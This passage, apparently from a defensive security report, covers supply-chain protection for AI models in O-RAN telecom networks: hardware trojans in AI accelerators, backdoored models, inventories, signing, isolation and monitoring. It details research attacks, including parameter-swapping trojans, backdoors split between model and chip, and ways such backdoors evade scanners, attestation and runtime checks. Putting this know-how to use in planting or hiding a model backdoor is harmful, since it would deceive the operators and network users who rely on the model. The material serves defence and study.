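Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from processors on an approved list, or from machines in verified locations. An approved list would stop an attacker from using a key taken from another company's server, but not one taken from the operator's own machines. An attacker could steal such a key before delivery, in a warehouse or at a contractor's premises, by extracting it from a server with removable memory, then taking out the interposer and sending the machine on. The server would arrive with genuine firmware and pass every later check, while the attacker could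 use the key to impersonate it.

An operator knows where each of its servers should be, so it can more easily spot a copied identity. The checker can refuse a report that arrives from the wrong part of the network or from a server that is already running elsewhere. It can also give each site only the keys that site needs, so a thief who copies one server's identity can't unlock the models and credentials of the whole network.

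## Hidden circuits in AI chips

Attestation can confirm which firmware a server loaded and which chip signed the report, but not that the chip's circuits do only what their designer intended. A hardware trojan, which is a malicious change to those circuits, would leave the firmware and the signing key unchanged. Researchers have built trojans for AI accelerators in the laboratory, and journalists and governments have alleged that companies shipped tampered or backdoored hardware. None of the research or reporting below documents a trojan in an AI chip on sale.

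### Who could alter a chip

Designers first describe in code what a chip should do. They usually write only part of the description and buy the rest from other companies as ready-made blocks called IP cores. Design software then builds the circuit from standard cells, which are small stock circuits that each do one basic operation, and arranges them in a layout. Most design companies send the layout to another company's factory. Nvidia, for example, ordered 300,000 of its H20 chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in one week in 2025, according to *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao*, a report in the Vietnamese trade publication Điện tử Ứng dụng.

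Any of these companies could tamper with the chip. *EVHA* (2022) also counts the packaging company, the test facility and the end user as possible attackers. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single factory employee with access to the layout files could swap cells, and normal production would then make the altered chips. Attackers at different stages could also work together, and NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) proposes a way to score how severe such combinations are.

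Inspectors mainly check a finished chip by comparing it with its layout file, so whether they could see tampering depends on the stage at which it happened.

| Stage | What an attacker might do | Does the chip still match its layout file? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Add a circuit to the description | Yes |
| Bought-in block | Sell a block that already contains a trojan | Yes |
| Design software | Insert a circuit while producing the layout | Yes |
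| Transfer to the factory, or the factory itself | Change the layout or the masks, the stencils that print it on silicon | No |
| Packaging | Add a second chip inside the package | Yes, but the package holds an extra part |
| Distribution | Swap the chip, or add a part to the circuit board | Not if the chip is a substitute |

A typical trojan has two parts. The trigger circuit waits for a condition, such as a rare value or a date, and the payload circuit then does the damage, for example by altering a result or copying a key. Ordinary tests seldom produce this condition. If the condition is one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

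### Thirty parameters swapped inside an accelerator

The fullest demonstration on AI hardware is *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023). An accelerator's maker doesn't know which models customers will run on it, so the paper's trojan does nothing at first. Once the chip is in use, the attacker obtains the customer's model, works out a backdoor for it and loads that backdoor into the trojan.

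The researchers chose the Vitis AI DPU, a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, and ran it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. They targeted VGG-16, a neural network that recognised German traffic signs. The attack was meant to make the network classify a stop sign as "right of way" whenever a small patch appeared in the picture.

An accelerator has little spare memory, so the backdoor had to change as few parameters as possible. The team trained a copy of the model to minimise

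loss(stop sign → "stop") + loss(stop sign with patch → "right of way") + *λ* · ‖*δ*‖

where *δ* is the list of changes to the parameters and *λ* sets the penalty for making them. They altered only the final layer, then threw away the smaller changes that the backdoor could do without. They didn't need the original training data, and used 30 photographs of stop signs that they took in their own city.

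With a patch covering 6.25% of the picture, seven changes gave a 90% success rate in software. Accelerators, however, usually work with rounded 8-bit numbers. One version of the method needed only two changes, but these were so large that they stretched the 8-bit scale and altered 43,739 stored values. The team therefore chose a version that made more changes, each of them smaller.

The accelerator can't hold a whole model, so it fetches the parameters from the computer's main memory in pieces. The trojan is in the part that fetches them, and it checks the memory address of each piece against a short list. When an address matches, the trojan replaces the lines that contain the chosen parameters with its own copies before the calculation starts.

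With 30 parameters replaced, the patch fooled the model 78.15% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 94%. The unaltered model scored 94.49% on the same hardware, after losing three points to rounding. The trojan made the accelerator's circuitry 0.24% larger and didn't slow it down. Replacing more parameters raised the success rate to 83% at most.

Warnecke and colleagues describe the 30 parameters as 0.069% of the model, but that seems to be their share of the final layer alone, which has about 44,000 parameters. The whole network has millions, so the 30 are a smaller share of the model than they claim.

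Warnecke and colleagues loaded the backdoor by reconfiguring the FPGA, and never built the hidden programming interface that a chip with fixed circuits would need. They argue that the attack would carry over to chips such as Google's TPU, which has a similar architecture. That is plausible, but they didn't test it on a TPU or a GPU. The attacker needs access twice, first to the design or the factory and later to the installed device and its model. They think that states and multinational corporations could get this access.

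### Why checking the model finds nothing

The trojan swaps the model's parameters only after they enter the accelerator, so the operator's copy never changes. The file on disk and the parameters in main memory still have the right hash and a valid signature. A backdoor scanner would find nothing, because the weights it examines contain no backdoor. An accuracy test would show only the loss that rounding normally causes. If the trojan was in the design from the start, attestation would also pass, because the chip and its firmware are genuine.

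Further training might not remove the problem either. The team trained three models for 20 more rounds and applied a backdoor after each round, and the attack's success rate stayed high. A completely new model would be safer, at least until the attacker obtained a copy of it.

The trojan does change the accelerator's output, so Warnecke and colleagues suggest running the same rounded model in software and comparing many of its answers with the accelerator's. This is the same as the second-runtime check, except that the second run has to use different hardware. They also suggest shuffling the order in which the parameters reach the accelerator. The trojan would then fail to find its targets, but the operator wouldn't learn that it was there.

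### Backdoors split between model and chip

*HAMLOCK* (2025), a later attack by Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, needs even less circuitry and divides the backdoor between the model and the chip. The attacker alters the model's weights so that up to three neurons produce unusually large values when the trigger appears in the input. The altered model still gives the right answer on its own. A trigger circuit in the accelerator detects the large values, and a payload circuit then changes the model's final scores.

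The payload exploits the way computers store numbers. In the common 32-bit format, a number is

*x* = ± 1.*f* × 2^(*e* − 127)

where *f* holds the digits and *e* is an 8-bit exponent. Adding *b* to the exponent multiplies the number by 2^*b*. If the model scores "stop sign" at 6 and "right of way" at 2, adding 2 to the second exponent turns that score into 8, and the wrong answer wins. The chip needs only a comparison and a small addition, so the extra circuitry can be as little as 0.01% of the accelerator.

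The attack worked every time on three standard image collections, with a negligible loss of accuracy, and the altered models got past current backdoor scanners. Amgain and colleagues also call the circuit undetectable, but they infer this from its size and ran no hardware tests. Their attacker has to influence both the model and the chip, and they don't consider commercial GPUs or ordinary processors. The threat applies mainly to custom accelerators for small devices.

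*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) shows that a backdoor can exploit differences between chips that nobody has tampered with. Different accelerators round numbers slightly differently. An attacker can adjust a model's weights so that, for a chosen input, this difference makes the model reach one decision on one accelerator and a different decision on another. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time and didn't affect the model's general performance. An operator that tested a model on one make of accelerator and ran it on another could miss the backdoor. When two untampered chips produce different results, the cause may be the model.

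### Comparing finished chips with their designs

In 2023 Puschner and colleagues tested how well microscope images reveal tampering, in an experiment called *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They used chips from four manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, with smaller numbers meaning finer structures. They couldn't modify finished chips, so one member changed the design files after the chips were made. The others then searched for differences between the files and the chips without knowing what or where they were.

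Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* reports that the researchers found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. They also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

Dorschel and colleagues went back to the same images with a new method. Their comparison covers 24 swaps of one standard cell for another, six on each chip. (The other 16 changes were presumably of different kinds, such as alterations to the filler cells that occupy unused space.)

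| Generation | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method looks at vias, the vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots in the images. It did badly on the 65-nanometre chip because bright flaws in that chip's images resembled vias. The perfect detection score calls for some caution because the team developed the method on images that had been public for years.

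### Cells that look the same and do the opposite

The more worrying result concerns swaps that nobody made in 2023. Dorschel and colleagues averaged up to 50 images of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared every pair of cells that had the same width and different functions. Their similarity score is

*S* = matching vias / all vias in both cells

so a pair in which 12 of 16 vias line up scores 0.75, and a score of 1 means that the method can't tell the cells apart. The 28-nanometre library had five such pairs, the 90-nanometre and 40-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had none, though its closest pair scored 0.97.

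Nearly all the look-alikes had opposite functions. For example, a buffer passes a signal on unchanged, while an inverter flips it from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. An attacker who swaps one for the other can reverse a decision inside the chip without moving any wires.

To see what this could do, the team altered the layout of Ibex, an open processor design. Two swaps in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges, so any program could read protected keys. The team simulated the altered designs but didn't manufacture them. The trojan has no trigger, so a tester who tried a forbidden action would notice it at once. A version that waited for a signal would need many more swaps.

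Sharper images would help only in part, because some cells have identical via patterns. Special microscopy can show differences in the chemical treatment of the silicon, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly across a whole chip. Designers can instead leave out the look-alike cells with little overhead. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine problem cell types from the 28-nanometre design, the chip grew by 0.013% and used 0.022% more power. Only the chip's designer can do this, and only before manufacture.

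### What the imaging needs

An operator that wanted to repeat the experiment would need the layout files, which chip companies do not normally give to customers. It would also have to destroy the chip. The Bochum team prepared each chip with chemicals and mechanical polishing, then took several thousand images of it with a scanning electron microscope, including 4,225 for the 65-nanometre chip. On the 28-nanometre chip, one hair or speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

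The analysis afterwards is easier. Ordinary computers are enough for it, according to the conference talk *Unlocking Hardware Security* by Walendy, e7p and Becker. The slowest step in the newer method, finding the vias on the 28-nanometre chip, took about 20 hours on a laptop.

Current AI processors are made with much finer processes than 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as structures shrink, but they have data on only one library that small.

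Imaging would also miss the trojan in *Evil from Within* if the chip's designer or the supplier of a design block had inserted it, because the layout file would contain the trojan and the finished chip would match the file. On an FPGA, imaging would not show the trojan at all, since the circuit is loaded as a configuration file.

Somebody therefore has to search the design itself, and the tools for this vary in how well they work. In *TROJAN-GUARD*, Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to find trojans in design code, and it caught 92.30% of those in their own collection. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) planted harmless patterns that imitate trojans in much larger circuits, with up to tens of millions of connections. Representative detectors of a similar type failed to find them. The results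 don't contradict each other, because the two teams worked at different stages of design, but the second team's circuits are closer in size to a real AI chip. Both approaches require the design files.

### The Supermicro allegations

In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro server boards during manufacture in China. According to Fortune's (2018) summary, the chips looked like another small component and let spies modify a server's operating system and take control of it. Security testers had supposedly found them while examining Elemental, a video-compression company that Amazon was about to buy. The reported chips would have been separate parts added to a circuit board, not changes inside a processor.

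Bloomberg said that 17 sources had confirmed its story, according to Tech Monitor. Apple and Amazon, which Bloomberg named as victims, rejected the story outright. AIwire (2018) reported that Supermicro and the Chinese government also flatly denied it.

Days later Bloomberg published a second report, which alleged that a large American telecom company had found an implant in the Ethernet connector (the network socket) of a Supermicro server and removed the machine. According to Fox Business' *Hacked Supermicro system at US telecom firm*, experts had inspected the server after noticing "unusual communications" from it. Supermicro replied that customers' security and the integrity of its products were core to its business.

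The telecom claim has weaker support than the first report. HSToday noted that all the key claims in the telecom story came from one person, Yossi Appleboum of the security company Sepio Systems. He gave Bloomberg documents and analysis, but Bloomberg did not publish or describe them. AppleInsider reported that a non-disclosure agreement kept him from naming the customer, so reporters had no company they could ask to confirm or deny the story.

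The security expert Bruce Schneier thought the original story was plausible but untrue. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, Schneier (2018) argued that if someone had put malicious chips on boards in large numbers, a photograph of one would have appeared by then, and that there are easier ways to plant a backdoor in network equipment. He also noted denials from the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

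Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a sequel in February 2021, when Fortune (2021) still described the original as "contentious and widely disputed". None of these accounts describes an implant that an independent laboratory has examined. This absence is strong evidence against the claim of widespread tampering. It is weaker evidence against the telecom claim, which concerned a single server, but that claim rests on one person's account of unpublished documents, which isn't enough to establish it.

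### China's questions about the H20

The H20 is a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor security risks" in the chip and to hand over documents. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and American AI experts' statements that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

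The regulator's statement relies on what Americans had said in public, without citing a test of an H20 or describing a circuit. Điện tử Ứng dụng names one of these Americans, Representative Bill Foster, who believed that many existing chips, including Nvidia's, already contained location technology. He backed the Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton and others proposed in May 2025 to require location checks on advanced AI chips.

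Nvidia denies that its chips have backdoors. Nobody has published evidence that they do, but buyers can't inspect the design to check. Buyers also have reason to worry about functions that the manufacturer discloses. If a law required chips to report their location or shut down on command, an operator abroad would depend on whoever controlled that function.

### Checking where a chip is

Nvidia has developed its own location check. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes optional software that customers would install, expected first on Blackwell GPUs. The software uses the chip's attestation features and measures how long messages take to travel to and from Nvidia's servers.

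The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply takes *t* milliseconds, the distance in kilometres is at most

*d* = 200 · *t* / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network is congested. The check also relies on the chip's signing key. A thief who had extracted that key, as TEE.fail did with Intel's, might be able to answer from a permitted country on behalf of a chip somewhere else.

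Nvidia has yet to release the tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The article reports that the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 B300 chips, which American rules bar from export to China, in China Telecom's network. Lava found them through Nvidia's monitoring software, which some data centres leave open to the internet without a password, but it couldn't tell where the chips were. Nvidia didn't dispute the finding and called smuggling a "nonfactor".

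An operator that buys through such channels can't know who handled the chips on the way, so a swapped or altered part would be much harder to trace. Lava's discovery also shows that badly protected monitoring software can give outsiders an inventory of an operator's AI hardware.

The dispute over the H20 has not stopped trade altogether. In December 2025 the American government allowed Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Nvidia is selling only small numbers of the chip, partly because the Chinese government has been slow to approve purchases.

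### What an operator can test

An operator can run the second-runtime check on a random share of the steering LSTM's live forecasts, with the second run on another manufacturer's processor. Acceptance tests can't replace this check, because both processors will agree unless the test data happen to include the trigger. If the processors disagree, the cause could be a trojan, a manipulated model or an ordinary fault. The operator may not be able to tell which, but it can stop using that combination of model and chip. Repeating the run takes much more computing for a large language model, and the operator might be able to check only a small sample.

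This comparison would miss a trojan that leaks data without changing the results. Monitoring network traffic is a better way to catch that kind. An AI server at a cell site should contact only a few known addresses, so any other connection deserves investigation. Such monitoring supposedly revealed the alleged telecom implant, and it is a sensible precaution whether or not that story is true.

Parts added to a circuit board are easier to look for than altered circuits inside a chip. A technician can compare the board with photographs of a trusted one, but would have to X-ray or open a network connector to look for a part inside it.

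Destroying a few chips for imaging makes sense only against some attacks. If the factory changed the masks, every chip made with them has the trojan, so one sample is enough. If someone swapped 1% of the chips during distribution, the operator would have to destroy about 300 to have a 95% chance of including a swapped one.

Most operators will have to ask the chip company whether it protects its layout files on the way to the factory, avoids look-alike cells and images samples from each production run. But a radio equipment maker that commissions its own chips holds the layout files and can order the imaging itself.

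## Checking a third-party model before an operator installs it

An operator that buys the steering xApp has little control over how its parts were made. Teppo (2024), an Ericsson security specialist, explains in the presentation *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks* that vendors control how they develop a product and whose components they put in it, while operators control which vendors they choose and how they deploy and run the product. An operator can therefore check the xApp on arrival, restrict it in service and remove it if something goes wrong.

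The O-RAN Alliance's security group has written rules for most of these steps. The European standards body ETSI published the June 2025 edition as *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025). In such documents, "shall" marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation. The rules assign much of the checking to the SMO (Service Management and Orchestration), the system an operator uses to install and manage its O-RAN software.

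### An inventory for the steering xApp

A vendor must supply a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the product's components, with every delivery, including patches. The SBOM gives each component's supplier, name, version, dependency relationships and any other available unique identifier, along with the SBOM's author and date. The vendor must sign it and write it in SPDX, CycloneDX or SWID format. ETSI bars vendors from listing known vulnerabilities in the SBOM because that information goes out of date, and suggests that operators regularly check the components against public databases instead.

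These fields suit ordinary software, but a vendor could fill in all of them, listing the model as one more file, without disclosing anything about its training. An AI bill of materials also documents the model's details, architecture, usage and training data, according to the *Mobile Telecom Security Landscape Blog* (2024) from GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators.

CycloneDX has a component type for models. An entry for the steering model might look like this, with the hash shortened:

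```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "load-forecaster",
  "version": "4.2.0",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7c1e..."}],
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "architectureFamily": "LSTM",
      "datasets": [{"ref": "cell-load-2025"}]
    }
  }
}
```

SPDX has had separate records for models and datasets since version 3.0, linked by relationships such as "trained on". ETSI mentions the 2021 international standard for SPDX, which lacks these records, so an operator that wants them should specify version 3.0 or later in its contract.

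Here is a short inventory for an invented release of the xApp:

| Component | Kind | Version | Supplier | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| steering-xapp | Application | 4.2.0 | xApp vendor | Orders handovers |
| load-forecaster | Model, safetensors file | 4.2.0, trained 12 March 2026 | xApp vendor | Forecasts the load in each cell |
| cell-load-2025 | Dataset | Copy of 31 December 2025 | Another mobile operator | Trained the model |
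| torch | Package | 2.10.0 | PyTorch project | Loads and runs the model |
| lightning | Package, training only | 2.6.1 | Lightning project | Ran the training loop |
| Base image | Container | Identified by hash | Outside publisher | Supplies Python and system libraries |

### Using the inventory on the day of the Lightning attack

If the operator had held this inventory on 30 April 2026, when attackers published Lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, a search for those versions would correctly have found nothing, because the vendor had trained the model in March with 2.6.1.

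A search for the package name alone is more useful. It shows that the xApp's vendor works with Lightning and might have installed a malicious version that day. The malware stole credentials, so the main danger to the operator lies in the vendor's next update, which an attacker holding the vendor's keys could have altered. The operator can respond in this order:

1. It stops automatic updates from every vendor whose inventory lists Lightning.
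2. It searches its own training and build machines for the two bad versions, and isolates any machine that installed one.
3. It asks each of those vendors whether any of their machines installed either version, and whether they have replaced their credentials, including the keys they sign with.
4. It accepts a vendor's next release only after receiving those answers and checking which Lightning version the new inventory lists.

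A plain software bill of materials (SBOM) for the delivered container would probably not have listed Lightning. Lightning organises training, and the finished LSTM can run without it, so a vendor could correctly leave it off a list of what it shipped. The operator also has to ask which tools were used in training.

Because OSV's entry for the attack names the wrong package, the operator should search for both lightning and pytorch-lightning.

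The list may also omit deeper dependencies. ETSI requires it to cover top-level components and, for open-source software, a second level. Intercom reportedly received Lightning through pyannote-audio. If an xApp used pyannote-audio directly, Lightning would be at the second level and should appear on the list. With one more package between the xApp and Lightning, the vendor could follow the rule and still leave Lightning out.

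### What the inventory cannot show

The vendor writes the inventory, and the operator can verify only part of it. The operator can scan the container and compare the packages inside with the list. Ericsson's paper with AT&T describes a similar practice, in which operators scan a vendor's software, expect to find only problems already disclosed in the release notes, and take any others back to the vendor. This is the companies' own account, and it gives no figures on how often the scans find undisclosed problems.

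There is no comparable check for training data. If the vendor left a dataset out of its declaration, an operator could not normally tell from the weights. A hash would confirm which file the vendor declared, but not whether the vendor also used others. A complete and honest declaration would look the same if someone had poisoned the data before the vendor received it.

The operator could learn more by retraining the model from the same data, code and settings, then comparing the two models' forecasts. *MLSecOps*, Ericsson's white paper on its own approach, says that a development team's automated training pipeline should similarly produce a model that behaves like the one from the original experiments. Retraining is harder between companies. In the invented inventory, the telemetry came from another mobile operator, which would be unlikely to want a competitor to have it. Retraining would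 also reproduce any backdoor in the declared data.

Katsis and colleagues criticise earlier surveys for leaving out reproducible builds, training metadata and watermarks as ways to verify models that buyers can't read. A watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a model's maker, could help expose a substituted model, but a poisoned model from the real maker would also carry the right mark.

An entry can also describe a component's release correctly but not match the file the operator received. ETSI's minimum fields include a version number for each component but not a hash. Adding hashes would let the operator detect a file that an attacker had inserted into an existing release.

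### Signing a model as a list of hashes

A signature on the weights alone leaves the rest of the download unprotected. Arif and colleagues showed this when they changed a model's answers through files that the signature did not cover. The vendor can avoid the problem by hashing every file, putting the names and hashes in a list *M*, and signing the list:

*M* = (name₁, *H*(file₁)), …, (nameₙ, *H*(fileₙ))

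*s* = Sign(private key, *H(M)*)

The operator verifies the signature on the list of the model's file hashes, then recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the list. It also has to reject any file that isn't on the list, because a program might load a Python script that an attacker had placed beside the genuine weights.

An attacker can't change what the operator checks, as Binarly did with Supermicro's firmware, because the signature covers the list itself.

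The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, uses the same basic design in its model-signing project. For xApp and rApp packages, ETSI allows either this design or a single signature over the whole package. Both options reveal any change, but the list also shows which file changed, which helps when the vendor replaces only the weights.

ETSI adds a signature from the operator. The operator first installs a root certificate, which must arrive separately from the package, so that it can recognise genuine vendor certificates. When the package arrives, the SMO checks the vendor's signatures. The operator then signs the package and places it in its software catalogue, and the platform checks both signatures each time it starts the xApp. A thief with the vendor's key could make a package with a valid vendor signature, but would still have to get it through the operator's intake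 checks. The protection from the operator's signature therefore depends on how good those checks are. A release from a hijacked build pipeline like LiteLLM's would arrive with a valid vendor signature, and the operator would add its own unless a later check found the problem.

According to Ericsson, a model inside a product may not need its own authenticity check if the product's signature covers it, but a model that arrives separately, such as an updated version, does. ETSI requires application updates to meet the same standards as the original package. It isn't obvious that a file of retrained weights counts as an application update, so the contract should make clear that it does.

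### Scanning and testing in isolation

The vendor has to certify its own package, and ETSI suggests doing this with vulnerability scans and penetration tests (attempts to break in). The operator then has to test the package for known vulnerabilities, and the vendor has to fix what the operator finds. The operator's test would catch an xApp that still used a PyTorch version with the flaw in its restricted loader, but not new malicious code or a backdoor in the weights. The operator can reduce the risk from model files by accepting only safetensors or ONNX, or by running a strict scanner on any other format.

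For the isolated test, the operator runs the xApp on a copy of the RIC that has no connection to the live network. The operator feeds it recorded telemetry and checks its forecasts, its handover orders, the connections it tries to open and the data it requests. A fake credential planted in its settings would help reveal credential theft. Ericsson recommends keeping test data in time order. For the steering model, that means testing on telemetry from after the training period, ideally from the operator's own network, so that the vendor could not have trained the model on it.

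Teppo warns that AI systems are hard to assess because they can give different results for the same input and change over time. This is less of a problem for the steering LSTM, which gives the same forecast for the same input until the vendor replaces it.

The test is good at catching malicious code that acts immediately, as Lightning's did, but much weaker against backdoors. If a trigger occurs by chance once in a million windows and an xApp reads one window a second, a one-day test has an 8% chance of including the trigger and a one-week test has a 45% chance, by the same arithmetic as for spot-checking a runtime's outputs. If the attacker chose a pattern that never occurs naturally, no amount of recorded telemetry would include it.

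### Limiting what the xApp may do

An xApp that passes these tests may still be malicious, so the operator should give it as little access as possible. ETSI's approach starts by giving each running copy of the xApp its own identity. During installation the xApp receives a temporary credential, which it uses to register with the RIC platform. It creates its own key pair, the platform assigns it a random identifier, and the operator's certificate authority issues a certificate containing that identifier. The xApp uses the certificate for its later requests, so the operator can trace each request to one copy and cut that copy off.

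The platform must then enforce the operator's policies on what each xApp may discover, read and control. For the steering xApp, a strict policy might look like this:

| Resource | Allow | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Reading measurements for the cells it steers | Writing measurements, or reading those of other regions |
| Commands to base stations | Handovers in those cells | Changes to transmission power or slices |
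| Shared database | Reading the rApp's preferences, writing its own forecasts | Changing other programs' data |
| Outside connections | None | All, including DNS |

Even under this policy, the xApp could still send phones to the wrong cells, because ordering handovers is its job.

An operator can reduce the damage from a hijacked copy of a model by limiting each copy to one area. In a network of 10,000 cells, a copy limited to 200 cells could control only 2% of the network if hijacked. This helps less against a backdoored model, because every copy would contain the same backdoor, and an attacker who could deliver the trigger everywhere could activate them all.

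The O-RAN Alliance requires the RIC to authenticate each xApp that uses its databases and to control what the xApp may access. This addresses a weakness that the Alliance's security group found in an earlier study, provided the products on sale meet the requirement. The Alliance leaves the exact permissions to the operator, and Katsis and colleagues also find gaps in the guidance on buying and onboarding third-party models.

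### Monitoring and withdrawal

Once the xApp is live, the RIC has to check that data from base stations is valid and does not arrive too fast, and log any failure. ETSI gives a range check as an example of a validity check. A range check might catch a malfunctioning base station, but it would miss a backdoor trigger made of ordinary values. The projection defence would catch only some of those triggers.

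One rule requires an xApp to compare its own resource use with the limits in its package and send an alarm if they don't match. This would catch a fault in a benign xApp, but a malicious one could withhold the alarm, so the platform should take its own measurements. O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026), an account of the security group's work, lists alarms for abnormal resource use among the requirements for continuous monitoring.

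Researchers have proposed checking the running program too. *Toward a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* combines message inspection and a detector for poisoned telemetry with a challenge to the xApp while it runs. In a typical challenge of this kind, the platform sends a random number *r*, and the xApp has to return

*H*(*r* ‖ its own code)

The platform compares the xApp's answer with one computed from the approved copy. The random number prevents the xApp from replaying an old answer. This check can expose code that someone altered after installation, but it would miss a backdoor that was already in the approved copy. Altered code might also pass if it kept a clean copy of the original to hash.

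If the operator withdraws the xApp, ETSI requires the operator to revoke the xApp's certificates, access tokens and identifiers, and to write a report. Base stations can go back to their own handover rules in the meantime. Ericsson points out that signed model versions let an operator return to a known good one after one is corrupted.

An attacker can reinstall an old release that has a valid signature and a known flaw. ETSI says that applications should have protection against such downgrades, but does not make it mandatory. Banning all older versions would prevent these attacks, but would also stop the operator from returning to a good version. The operator could instead keep a list of withdrawn versions that the platform refuses to start, and require a named person to approve any return to an older one.

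ETSI also recommends archiving old data and software. If researchers later published a suspect model's trigger, the operator could test the archived copy and search its stored telemetry for the times when the trigger had appeared.

### What O-RAN and 3GPP require for AI models

ETSI's June 2025 edition has no section on AI models, so they fall under the general rules for applications. The O-RAN ALLIANCE has since added one. Referring to version 14.0, of February 2026, it lists 14 mandatory items under AI security, including model integrity and confidentiality, secure data sourcing, data poisoning prevention, adversarial training (training on deliberately manipulated inputs), differential privacy and explainable models.

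Of these, model integrity is the easiest for an operator to check, because a signature can establish it. "Data poisoning prevention" is a goal, and the account gives no test for whether a vendor has met it. Differential privacy usually reduces accuracy, and the added privacy may not be worth that loss in a model that forecasts cell load. An operator should ask which items apply to the vendor's model and what evidence the vendor has for each.

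According to the same account, the security group still has to specify several things, including supply chain protections, the asset data that operators need for their inventories, and protections for the layer that connects O-RAN software to accelerators. The last two would affect the steering xApp directly, since its inventory and possibly its hardware depend on them. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* also includes a new specification, version 1.00, for the format and content of the package that an operator brings into the SMO.

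3GPP, the body that writes the global standards for mobile networks, has long-standing rules for base-station software. According to the summary in ETSI's annex, a base station must use only authorised software and data, and must verify an update before installing it. The same rule would presumably apply to a model delivered in a base-station update, but it covers integrity and origin, not the model's behaviour.

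3GPP has also begun studying security for models that systems share. Its draft *TR 33.786* (2025) covers a service that helps applications use AI, and its two key issues are authorising the members that take part and securing access to models. The drafts belong to Release 20, a future version of the standards, and 3GPP's *Study on AIML Enablement Service Security* (2025) carries the usual warning against implementing drafts. The study doesn't cover the core network's own functions, such as NWDAF, the data analytics function that Teppo names as a place where operators use AI in the 5G core. Secure access controls who can fetch a model, but it would not protect an authorised recipient from a poisoned one.

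### What the GSMA's equipment scheme examines

The GSMA's Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS) gives operators a shared assessment of a vendor, so they don't each have to do their own. The GSMA's *Supply Chain Toolbox* (2025) describes its two parts. In the first, the vendor assesses its own development and maintenance processes against the scheme's requirements, then demonstrates them to independent auditors. In the second, authorised laboratories test the product against defined security requirements, and operators that buy it can receive the results.

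GSMA stresses that the evaluation covers a product and its processes at a single point in time, and that someone has to make sure the deployed code is the code the laboratory tested. This suits a base station with a few releases a year better than a model that a vendor retrains every month. After a year, the operator would be running a model about 12 versions newer than the one the laboratory tested.

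The GSMA's description of NESAS does not mention AI models. The O-RAN Alliance plans to use the scheme for its own equipment, but the test specifications it announced for 2026 cover the radio unit, the O-DU (one of the two base-station units that run as software) and the SMO, not the RIC or its xApps. Testing the SMO would still help, because it checks the signatures on every xApp package.

Ericsson reports that it assesses its basebands, the units that process radio signals, in line with NESAS. An operator can use the results as evidence about the base station and Ericsson's processes, but should not treat them as an assessment of another vendor's model.

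### Whether the checks are more than paperwork

A vendor can supply signed component lists and certificates for a malicious product, so these documents cannot be relied on to prevent an attack. Even an accurate inventory would not have stopped the LiteLLM or Lightning attacks, and it does not help against a hidden circuit or an unknown backdoor. A list of an xApp's components would not include the scanner in a supplier's build pipeline, where the March attack on LiteLLM probably began.

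Inventories are more useful after someone has discovered an attack. The list of organisations exposed in the March attack stayed private until August. An operator with good inventories could have found out on the first day which of its vendors used LiteLLM, asked them to replace their keys and held off installing their updates. Without inventories, it would have had to write to every vendor and wait for answers while any stolen keys still worked. Nobody appears to have measured the time saved in a real telecom case, so this argument is based on how the attacks unfolded.

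The benefit depends on how complete the inventories are. If a share *c* of the operator's applications have an inventory, and each inventory lists the component in question with probability *d*, a search will find about *c* × *d* of the affected applications. If 80% of applications have inventories and each inventory has a 70% chance of listing the application's training tools, the search would find about 56% of the affected applications. An operator that assumed the results were complete could be worse off than one that knew it had to ask everybody.

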